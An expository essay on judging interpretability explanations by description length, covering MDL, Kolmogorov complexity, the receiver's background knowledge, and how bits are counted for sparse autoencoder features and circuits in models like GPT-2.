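# Who is the receiver when an AI explanation is judged by its length?

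## What description length measures and what the receiver already knows

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, consists of billions of learned numbers called parameters, and a printout of them does not explain how the model works. Researchers therefore look for shorter explanations, such as a catalogue of the concepts the network represents, a diagram of the parts that carry out one task, or an English sentence about a single internal state. More than one explanation usually fits, and a common rule is to choose, among those that match the network equally well, the one that takes the fewest bits to send. The receiver may be a person, a learning algorithm, another model or a program that checks proofs, and the number of bits depends on what that receiver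 already has.

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, an activation has 768 numbers. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) traces one that closes brackets in a small language model. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from activations alone.

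*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) presents the SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend who does not have them. For each activation, the sender transmits a list of which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, the part of the SAE that holds the dictionary. The friend runs the decoder to turn each list into a close copy of the original activation. The *description length* of the explanation is the number of bits sent, here for the feature lists and the decoder together.

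This count leaves out whatever the friend had before the message arrived. The friend must already know how the sender writes numbers in binary and how to run a decoder. Such knowledge is part of the *shared background*, which consists of the code, concepts, dictionary, data and learning algorithm that the receiver holds in advance. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that "descriptions are always relative to some description method." His first example is a string of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated. A one-line program prints it, so its description is very short, but only for a receiver with a computer that runs the programming language.

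The bits counted may encode something other than the words a person reads. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the active features as the explanation, and note that a statement in natural language would take a further step of interpretation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the same distinction. It uses an automated procedure to produce English text from the active features, but measures conciseness by the number of bits the features take up. A feature with a one-word label can therefore take up as many bits as a feature with a page of caveats.

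### Codes as expectations

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains codes with a race between eight horses. Four of them have chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders have a chance of 1/64 each. Someone at the track wants to send the results of many races in as few bits as possible. Three bits per race are always enough, because they can distinguish eight horses. A better code gives the favourite the codeword 0, the next horse 10, the next 110, the next 1110, and each outsider a codeword of six bits. The average is then 2 bits per race.

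The codewords run together in one stream, so no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where each one stops. This makes short codewords scarce. A codeword of *l* bits uses up a share of 2^−l from a total budget of 1, a constraint known as Kraft's inequality. The favourite's single bit spends half the budget at once, and the other seven horses must make do with the rest. Positive shares that add up to at most 1 are just what probabilities are. Hence the fact that Grünwald labels the most important observation of his tutorial: for every probability distribution *p* there is a code whose lengths, up to rounding, are

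length(x) = −log₂ p(x)

and every such code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. An item with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and an item with probability 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. An item to which the receiver gives no probability at all has no codeword, and the sender cannot send it.

Choosing a code therefore means choosing what the receiver expects, or in Bayesian terms the receiver's prior. A bad prior can make the message longer than the string itself. Another of Grünwald's strings has about four times as many 0s as 1s. If the receiver expects that proportion, each 0 takes 0.32 bits and each 1 takes 2.32 bits, so 10,000 symbols take about 7,219 bits. With a code for fair coin tosses, the same string takes 10,000 bits. If the receiver expects four times as many 1s as 0s, it takes about 19,219 bits, nearly twice the length of the original string.

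Sender and receiver must also agree on the code before either sees the data. Anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that gives it the codeword 1, but that compression is meaningless. A code fixed in advance is unlikely to compress data much by luck. Grünwald shows that the chance of such a code shortening a string of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

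### The two-part code and the price of shared background

The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this kind of counting into a theory of inference. In the broad wording of Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. Rissanen's original version uses a *two-part code*, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) writes as

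L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe a model or rule M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D once the receiver has M.

Stating a rule shortens a message only if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. For the lopsided string, the sender first states how many 1s it contains, a whole number between 0 and 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. The receiver then knows how often to expect a 1, and the string itself takes 7,219 bits. The total is about 7,232 bits, well below the 10,000 bits of the raw string. For a string of fair coin tosses, the count still takes 13 bits but saves almost nothing, so the message is longer than the raw string.

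Most of the arbitrariness is in L(M). When M is a probability distribution, Grünwald sees only one reasonable code for the data, the one with lengths −log₂ p, but no such natural choice for the hypotheses. A hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and he warns that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Rissanen first addressed this by picking the code with the best worst case. Grünwald and Roos penalize each model by the negative logarithm of a probability that the statistician assigns to it, which in one version of the theory is formally the same as Bayesian model comparison. The *online code* never sends M, because sender and receiver retrain the same learner as the data arrive, so its length depends on the learning algorithm instead. The expectations therefore remain in the calculation, as a prior over models or as a choice of learner.

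Interpretability researchers seldom send just one message. They explain thousands of activations with one dictionary, and it helps to separate what the receiver pays once from what it pays every time:

total cost = cost of building the shared background + number of uses × cost per use

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the two-part code this way for networks that learn to label data. The predictor takes a fixed number of bits, and the labels take N times the average number of bits per label, where N is the number of labels. In an SAE the decoder is the fixed part, and Ayonrinde and colleagues observe that with enough data the feature lists take more bits than the decoder.

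Their figures for GPT-2 allow a rough estimate of how much data an SAE must encode before it saves more bits than its dictionary takes to send. An SAE with a dictionary of 25,000 features needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. The SAE therefore saves 3,971 bits per token, although the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, since its reconstructions capture only 93% of the variance in the original activations. The dictionary consists of 25,000 × 768 numbers, or 19.2 million, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens, the length of a novella. The dictionary thus adds very little to the description length per token over a large corpus, but for a receiver who wants to understand one sentence, it is by far the longest part of the explanation.

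In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a verbalizer model turns an activation into text and a reconstructor model turns the text back into an activation, so the receiver needs to know English instead of a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an SAE's vocabulary comes out of training and its entries are labeled later, by inspection, whereas an NLA uses ordinary English and needs no extra vocabulary. People who read English learned it long ago, and no formula in this literature counts that knowledge as part of an explanation's length. This is reasonable if the receivers are English speakers. But a length in English words and a length in SAE features leave out different background knowledge, so the bare numbers are hard to compare.

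Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, represents background of this kind as the y in K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a machine that already has y. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an environment that repeats one long, complicated sequence. A description of the environment from nothing is roughly as long as a description of the sequence. If y already contains the sequence once, a short instruction to copy it is enough. If y is unrelated to x, having it hardly changes the length.

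### Length against faithfulness

An explanation can always be shorter if it is allowed to be wrong, so length has to be judged together with *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the two-part code to explanations by replacing the data with the network's behaviour and the model with the explanation. L(M) is then the complexity of the explanation, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network, which is small when the explanation is faithful. They add that an explanation's complexity is subjective, because it depends on the interpreter's goals, priors and computing power.

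Statisticians usually minimise the sum of the two terms, because their data are noisy and a perfect fit would also fit the noise. An interpretability researcher has the complete network, free of noise, and can require an explanation to match it to any degree. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a threshold of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. Ayonrinde and colleagues similarly set an error tolerance for SAEs and define the optimal SAE as the one with the least description length within that tolerance.

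A researcher can also fix the length and look for the most faithful explanation. For a single receiver the two procedures are equivalent. Suppose that the best 10-bit explanation of an activation accounts for 50% of it, the best 40-bit explanation for 70%, and the best 100-bit explanation for 80%. A researcher who wants the shortest explanation that accounts for 70% gets the 40-bit one, and so does a researcher who wants the most faithful explanation within 40 bits. Both are choosing from the same list of best explanations. For a new receiver, explanations have different lengths and the list may change, so either procedure may return a different answer.

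Work on natural-language explanations mostly aims for faithfulness at a roughly fixed length. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) together to reconstruct an activation as closely as possible. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction does no better than the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. A first stage of training, on model-written summaries of text, typically yields 0.3 to 0.4, and full training brings the NLAs in their study to 0.6–0.8. The reconstruction error they minimise includes no penalty for length, and the explanations keep the style of the summaries, which are short paragraphs with topic headings. Although the explanations are in English, the receiver that determines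 the score is a model, the reconstructor.

Gauderis and colleagues distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. They point out that either kind of faithfulness is relative to some set of inputs. Two explanations can therefore be equally faithful on the inputs a researcher tested but differ on the next one.

### The sailor and the novice

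In an invented example, a single neuron in a language model fires on only 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. All of them, including *jib*, *halyard* and *mainsail*, have to do with sailing. A rule about letter combinations picks out the same 100 words. The concept and the spelling rule are equally accurate on the tested vocabulary, so the choice between them depends on length.

One receiver is a sailor who holds 1,024 concepts and considers each equally likely to come up. Naming "sailing" to the sailor takes −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. The other receiver is a novice who knows the 100 sailing words as strings of letters but has no concept that groups them, so the sender must list them all. Each word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.61 bits, and the full list takes about 1,561 bits. The spelling rule takes 60 bits for either receiver, because both know the alphabet.

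| Explanation | Bits for the sailor | Bits for the novice |
|---|---|---|
| The sailing words, by concept or by list | 10 | about 1,561 |
| The spelling rule | 60 | 60 |
| Shortest | the concept | the spelling rule |

Both columns explain the same neuron with the same accuracy. The order of the list doesn't matter, so a code for unordered sets saves about 525 bits, but the remaining 1,036 bits are still far more than 60.

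The choice matters for words outside the vocabulary. Suppose sailors coin a new term whose spelling breaks the rule. The neuron should fire on it if the concept is right, but not if the spelling rule is. The original 50,000 words cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher who picks the shorter one will make opposite predictions depending on whether the receiver is a sailor or a novice.

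The novice could learn the concept. That takes 1,561 bits once and, if the novice then reserves a 10-bit codeword for it, 10 bits for each later mention. From the 32nd mention onwards, this takes fewer bits in total than sending the full spelling rule every time. But the novice can also store the spelling rule, for 60 bits, and give it a 10-bit codeword, in which case the concept always takes more bits for this neuron. Learning the concept saves bits overall only if it also helps describe other neurons or circuits that no short spelling rule fits.

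### The invariance theorem and its constant

One way to try to remove the difficulty is to choose a universal receiver, one that can follow any description. Bédard introduces the idea with Alice, who wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Sending every digit at 4 bits each takes 40 billion bits. If Bob has a computer, Alice can instead send a formula for π and the number of digits to compute. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a given universal computer, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run.

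Programs have different lengths in different languages, and the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two languages and not on x. Putting an interpreter for language A, written in B, in front of the shortest program for x in A gives a program for x in B that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works from B to A, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python, where the difference between the shortest programs is bounded by the same fixed number of bits for every string. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) restates this kind of optimality in work on neural networks, saying that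 no other computable measure of description length compresses better, up to an additive constant.

So the constant stands for the length of a translator. In the sailing example, the counterpart of a translator is a glossary that teaches the novice everything the sailor knows. If each of the sailor's 1,024 concepts covers 100 words, the glossary runs to about 1.6 million bits. (The sailor and the novice are not universal computers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the missing glossary is the same sort of thing.)

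Rathmanner and Hutter describe how a receiver can be built to make any string look simple. For every string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit, because the builder has put the string into the machine. Similarly, a programming language could store a long string under the name *j*, and "print j" would then be a very short program. Translating that program into the computer's native code would reveal the string's length, since the translation has to contain the whole string. Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude such machines by admitting only "natural" ones, for which a short interpreter exists on an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that picking the most natural one for the purpose would be circular.

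The theorem is most useful for long strings, where the fixed constant is negligible. Grünwald remarks that it is of little use for small samples of data, and explanations that people can use tend to be short, so the constant may well exceed the difference in length between two candidates. Kolmogorov complexity also sets no limit on how long the receiver may compute, and Gauderis and colleagues note that this models people poorly. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so in practice researchers have to use narrower codes, each with its own built-in assumptions.

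Bushnaq and colleagues write in a section heading that interpretability demands minimum description length, "but of what kind of description?" Much of the answer depends on who receives the description. Some researchers count bits on the network alone, with no particular receiver in mind. Others have in mind a learner who is new to the task, another model, or a particular person with particular concepts.

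## First view: length can be measured on the network alone

People can judge whether a feature makes sense, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A training algorithm also cannot use the ratings directly because, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, they are not differentiable, meaning that nobody can calculate how a small change to an SAE would affect them. Researchers often train for *sparsity* instead, assuming that an activation is easier to understand when few features are active. They usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of active features per token.

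Counting bits is meant to improve on L0 without going back to human raters. A researcher needs only the activations, a dictionary and a code, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. Real structure in the network also shortens the code. If a network represents thousands of concepts but only a few of them matter for any given word, naming those few takes fewer bits than sending every number in the activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that SAEs compress activations for this reason. On this view, a short code is evidence about the network regardless of who the receiver is.

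Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses an SAE to measure how much information a layer holds in this compressed form. The measure is based on the strength of the SAE's active features, which the paper treats as the resources used for transmission. It doesn't require anyone to understand the features.

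Length can also be part of the training objective. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained many SAEs and picked the one with the shortest description, but they propose adding the length to the training loss. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes such an objective, with three terms that correspond to the bits for the remaining error, the bits for the active features, and a penalty for each dictionary entry that the code uses at all.

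### Counting the bits

Naming an active feature from a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and stating how strongly it fires takes B bits, so Ayonrinde and colleagues arrive at an upper bound:

bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2 come from this formula. The SAE has 65 active features per token, and each takes 14.6 bits to name and 7 bits to record its strength. The figure of 5,376 bits for the raw activation is also based on 7 bits per number.

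An SAE with fewer active features usually needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate, so log₂ D rises as L0 falls. A researcher who minimises L0 alone ignores this increase. An SAE can reach the lowest possible L0, which is 1, by storing a separate dictionary entry for every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the length of such a "one-hot" code for GPT-2, using one entry for each possible sequence of 128 tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257.

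They give the result as 13,993 bits per token, but their own formula gives about 2,006. Naming the entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits, and the strength adds 7. The printed figure is 1,999 × 7, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. With the correction, the SAE's code is still the shortest, but the one-hot code is only 1.4 times as long instead of ten times, and it is shorter than the raw activation. A better reason to reject the one-hot code is that its dictionary would have more than 10^601 entries. The comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, but no corpus could be large enough to make them negligible for this one.

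### Short codes that nobody can understand

Much shorter codes than the SAE's exist. To split GPT-2 between two devices, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, trained neural networks to compress the activations passed between them. With the split after the third of GPT-2's 12 blocks, about 150 bits per token were enough for the model to predict text as well as it did with uncompressed activations. The comparison with the SAE's 1,405 bits is loose because the SAE works on a different layer and aims to reproduce the activation, not the prediction. De Andrade and colleagues also appear to have trained GPT-2 itself with a penalty on bits, which would make its activations easier to compress. But the gap is large, and nothing in their method gives the individual numbers in the code a meaning that a person could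 learn.

A friend who has a copy of GPT-2 needs even less information. The sender can transmit only the text, at no more than 15.6 bits per token, and the friend can run the model to get every activation exactly. This code is very short, but it explains nothing about how GPT-2 works.

Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude codes like these with a second requirement, which they call *independent additivity*. The explanation of several active features together must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one:

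e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ)

The sum is ordinary vector addition for activations, and for English it usually means stringing words together, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine to describe a toy. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder adds up the directions of the active features. A decoder fails to meet it if the effect of one number depends on all the others.

The argument for the requirement is that human memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn what the features in each pair do together. This is a good reason, but it concerns people, not GPT-2. A receiver that could keep track of all the interactions would not need the requirement. So the method first limits the candidates to codes that suit a human receiver, then picks the shortest.

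### Strokes and split features

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. They rounded each feature's strength as coarsely as the error allowed, to about 5 bits, and calculated the length from how often each feature took each value.

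Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and fragments, while large dictionaries with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits, resembling stored examples from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising L0 would have favoured the large dictionaries instead. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at samples of them, and the SAEs encoded images rather than the activations of a language model.

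Their other test case is *feature splitting*. Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature of a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones. Sometimes this reveals a real distinction, but an SAE may also learn dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In the simplest example, an activation may contain concept A, concept B, both or neither. One dictionary has a feature for each concept. A split dictionary has three features, for A alone, B alone, and the two together. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the split dictionary always has the lower L0 because it needs only one active feature when both concepts are present.

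The number of bits depends on how often that happens. A feature that is active with probability p takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per activation, and the length of the code is the sum of these entropies over all features. Suppose that A and B are each present 10% of the time.

| | Both present 1% of the time (independent) | Both present 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
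| L0 without splitting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with splitting | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Bits without splitting | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits with splitting | 0.954 | 0.859 |

The split dictionary has the lower L0 in both columns. It has the shorter description length only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate feature for the pair, so description length seems the more sensible criterion.

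However, the rule depends on independent additivity. The entropies add up because the receiver decodes each feature separately. A receiver who decoded all the features jointly would find the two dictionaries equally long, since both report which of four cases occurred. Reporting the case takes 0.938 bits in the first column and 0.848 in the second, whatever the features are. The preference for one dictionary therefore comes from the human limit, not from the network.

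A similar calculation favours hierarchies. Suppose 20% of activations concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE might have one feature for birds and another for all other animals, which together take 0.938 bits. A code that first indicates whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.922 bits. Its L0 is higher, at 0.3 instead of 0.2, because a bird activates both features. The friend has to know the hierarchy in advance to tell when the second part of the message is missing.

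### What the friend gets for free

These calculations assume that the receiver already knows a lot. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) states part of this assumption explicitly. The sender and receiver agree on the SAE beforehand, so its parameters "do not count toward the rate". Counting them could change which explanation is shortest.

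The friend also knows how often each feature fires, because building a code with lengths H(p) requires knowing p. Those frequencies come from a corpus, so even with the same network and dictionary, a code fitted to legal contracts will have different lengths from one fitted to chat messages. Strictly, then, the measurement is of the network and a set of texts together. The lengths also depend on the kind of code. When de Andrade and colleagues compared three compression models after GPT-2's sixth block, two needed 20% and 89% more bits than the best for equally good predictions.

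Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the friend does not need to know what any feature means. The friend can rebuild an activation from the message "feature 4,017, strength 2" without knowing that feature 4,017 is about sailing. The calculation does not include the extra bits needed to turn the list of active features into English, which some later work calls the interpretation cost.

### Choosing the features first and the labels afterwards

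Leaving the labels for later causes its own problem. A person or a language model usually writes each label after looking at examples of text where the feature fires. The explanation of an activation is the list of labels for its active features. But a dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so the same activation can often be written as more than one combination of features.

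Suppose, as an invented example, that a dictionary contains a direction f₁ with the label "sailing" and a direction f₂ with the label "weather". It also contains f₃ = f₂ − f₁, which the labeller has called "weather on land". Then

f₁ + f₂ = 2f₁ + f₃

Both sides are the same activation, and each uses two features. The left side suggests a text about the weather at sea, while the right side suggests one that is very strongly about sailing and also about weather on land. Perfect labels would add up to the same meaning on both sides, but real labels are short and approximate. Sparsity and reconstruction error are equal for the two lists, so they give no reason to prefer either. A researcher could accept whichever list the encoder produces, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce the other one. The two-step procedure therefore has no unique best explanation.

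One reply is to choose by total description length, which depends on the strengths of the features as well as their number. If "sailing" fires with strength 1 in half of the cases where it is active and with strength 2 in a sixteenth of them, the first strength takes 1 bit to send and the second takes 4. The list on the left then has the shorter total description unless f₃ takes at least 3 fewer bits to send than f₂. Exact ties are still possible but should be rare.

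This makes the choice of features unique, but without considering their labels, which may be long or confusing even for the shortest list of features. An objective that picked the best explanation in English would have to count the features and their labels together, and the length of a label depends on the concepts its receiver has. So the reply works best if we give up measuring length on the network alone.

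Different dictionaries can also describe the same network. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that differed in the shapes their features could take. The autoencoders found the same subspace of the activations but learned different dictionary entries. This suggests that the subspace is a property of the network, while the individual features depend a good deal on the researcher's assumptions.

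Those assumptions affect the length too. In an ordinary SAE, a feature responds to one direction, so a concept that the network stores along both a direction and its opposite takes two features. Dooms and colleagues use features that depend on the square of the activation, so one feature can cover both directions. They argue that description length only makes sense for a class of models whose own length is well defined without reference to the data, and they propose polynomials as that class.

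### When the shortest code mixes concepts

Interpretability researchers want *monosemantic* features, which each stand for one concept, rather than *polysemantic* features, which mix several. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on mixing never lowers the number of active features needed for a given accuracy, and they show that under further assumptions it often raises that number. If the most accurate SAE with a given number of active features mixes concepts, any monosemantic SAE that is at least as accurate must use more active features.

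The smallest case has three concepts, say thunder, lightning and traffic, and a dictionary with room for two features. A monosemantic dictionary might have features for lightning and traffic and leave out thunder. Another dictionary replaces the lightning feature with one for thunder and lightning together. The monosemantic dictionary misses the thunder when both occur, while the mixed dictionary wrongly adds thunder when lightning occurs alone. So the mixed dictionary is more accurate if thunder accompanies lightning more than half the time.

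The mixed feature may not be a fault. In the table of split features above, Ayonrinde and colleagues would count a feature for a frequent combination as good compression. Mencattini and colleagues count it as polysemantic because they start with a list of true concepts and compare every feature with it. If the list contained "thunderstorm", the mixed feature could be monosemantic. Their list serves as a receiver's vocabulary. They also state that their strongest results hold in a toy model, with concepts at right angles to each other, and do not describe real SAEs exactly.

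In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show the same pressure in experiments. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features that tended to occur together. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0, so a researcher comparing the two by sparsity and accuracy would choose the SAE with the wrong features.

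Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used probes limited to a few SAE features each. These probes worked best at an L0 of around 200 in Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. With their dictionary of 32,768 features and 7 bits per strength, the formula for the bound gives 4,400 bits per token at an L0 of 200 and 1,100 at an L0 of 50. The longer code also gives a more accurate reconstruction, so this comparison does not refute description length, but it does show that a code with badly mixed features can look good when the error tolerance is loose.

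Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that description length cannot select L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because the method compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes the error. The objection is fair for the version with a fixed tolerance. An objective that also adds bits for the remaining error can compare SAEs of unequal accuracy, but someone has to decide how many bits to add for a given error.

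### SAE practice in 2025 and 2026

The most damaging evidence against SAEs came from practical tests. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in kinds of user prompts that had not appeared in training. They found that SAEs underperformed, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) cites two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines, both at detecting known concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. But it argues that SAEs, though poor for acting on concepts researchers already know, are useful for discovering ones they don't.

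In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where researchers can measure progress with practical tasks. By that standard, a short description has no value in itself. But the negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are only indirect evidence about description length, since standard SAEs are trained for sparsity and accuracy, not for the fewest bits.

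SAE research has continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant that averages over a whole conversation turn. Several other groups have changed what an SAE counts. In *SoftSAE* (2026), the number of active features varies with the input, so an activation containing more information gets a longer explanation. *C²R* (2026) attributes feature splitting to training objectives that reward sparsity on each sample separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across samples.

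*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that concept splitting has a geometric cause. Some concepts occupy several dimensions, and an accurate SAE must split such a concept if fewer features may be active than the concept has dimensions. The paper proposes counting groups of features instead of single features. A concept that needed many entries then needs only one group, so its description becomes shorter even though the network has not changed.

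Researchers still don't usually use bits to choose a dictionary. For example, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026) trains a separate SAE for each dictionary size and compares them by how well they support unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a model.

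## The first view applied to circuits, weights and proofs

The features of an SAE describe what a network represents at one point, but not how it computes one representation from another. To explain the computation, researchers look for circuits, and they often measure a circuit by its number of parts. Counting parts, like counting bits, needs no human judge. But the result depends on what the researcher counts as a part and how much the receiver already knows about each one.

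### Circuit size and minimality

One much-studied task is indirect-object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to", the model should continue with "Anna". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in the smallest GPT-2. They wanted the circuit to be minimal, meaning that removing any part had to change the result, at least once certain other parts were missing. The last condition allows for backup parts, which matter only when others fail. Circuits of different sizes can pass this test, so a circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest one that does the task.

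The size of a circuit also doesn't show how long its algorithm is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a finding that larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models, need more components for this task but use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva's own experiment supports the claim that the algorithm is the same. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they checked whether a model's internal representations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. A score near 1 means this comparison could not tell the two models apart. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families.

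A receiver who wants only the algorithm could use the same message for Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but a receiver who wants to know which components carry it out needs a longer message for the larger model. Sun and Toneva also point to work showing that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can carry out one algorithm.

Counting a circuit's parts leaves out a lot of shared background. A list of components does not include their weights, so the receiver must already have the network. The same is true of an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each part influenced the others on a particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use such graphs, point out that nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The receiver also needs to know what to put in place of the parts outside the circuit. Researchers often fix them at their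 average activation over a large body of text, and the count does not include those averages.

### The choice of unit

The 2022 circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them, so naming one takes about 7 bits. But each head contains nearly 200,000 parameters, and its name doesn't describe what they do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use much smaller units. They count as a node each neuron and each place where a neuron reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. A neuron that reads one number and writes one number is a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

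Other researchers build circuits from the features of SAEs or *transcoders*. A transcoder is a wide network with few active features that stands in for one of the model's layers. Gao and colleagues object that these circuits hide complex computations inside the features and may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's mechanisms.

Gauderis and colleagues separate the costs involved. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to describe the decomposed network:

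representation cost = bits for the wiring + bits for the parts

Smaller parts each take fewer bits to describe, but there are more of them to connect to the receiver's concepts. The SAE calculations leave out the bits needed for these connections, called the *interpretation cost*. Splitting a network into simpler parts shortens the explanation only if the representation cost falls by more than the interpretation cost rises. According to Gauderis and colleagues, recent methods have mostly reduced the representation cost, because changing a decomposition is easier than measuring how well it fits human concepts.

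The labelling procedure of Bushnaq and colleagues gives an idea of how much information a receiver needs to learn a circuit's parts. They split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active parts, by a method described below, so naming one takes 13.3 bits. To find out what a part does, they gave another language model up to 30 passages of up to 41 tokens in which the part matters, together with some statistics, and asked for an eight-word label. At 15.6 bits per token, the passages alone take up to 19,200 bits for each part. A circuit of 30 such parts takes about 400 bits to name, but this short description is enough only for a receiver who already understands the parts. A receiver who has to learn them from examples needs up to 576,000 bits more. Ordinary compression would shorten the passages, but not enough to close this gap.

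Gauderis and colleagues prove that reducing the representation cost always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter codewords to representations that are easier to interpret. They suggest choosing a code that favours sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations, because they expect people to find these easier. If they are right, a researcher can minimise bits without consulting anyone, but has still built an assumption about human receivers into the code.

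### Splitting the weights

Circuits made of heads or neurons use parts that the network's designers chose. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for parts in the weights. They treat all the network's parameters as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors called *parameter components*. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and several layers, and one component could contain all of those weights. Removing that component should leave the output unchanged on inputs unrelated to the sky.

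To decide among the many possible splits, Braun and colleagues use the description length of the components that the network needs for an input x:

L(x) = Σ over the components needed (log₂ C + α × rank)

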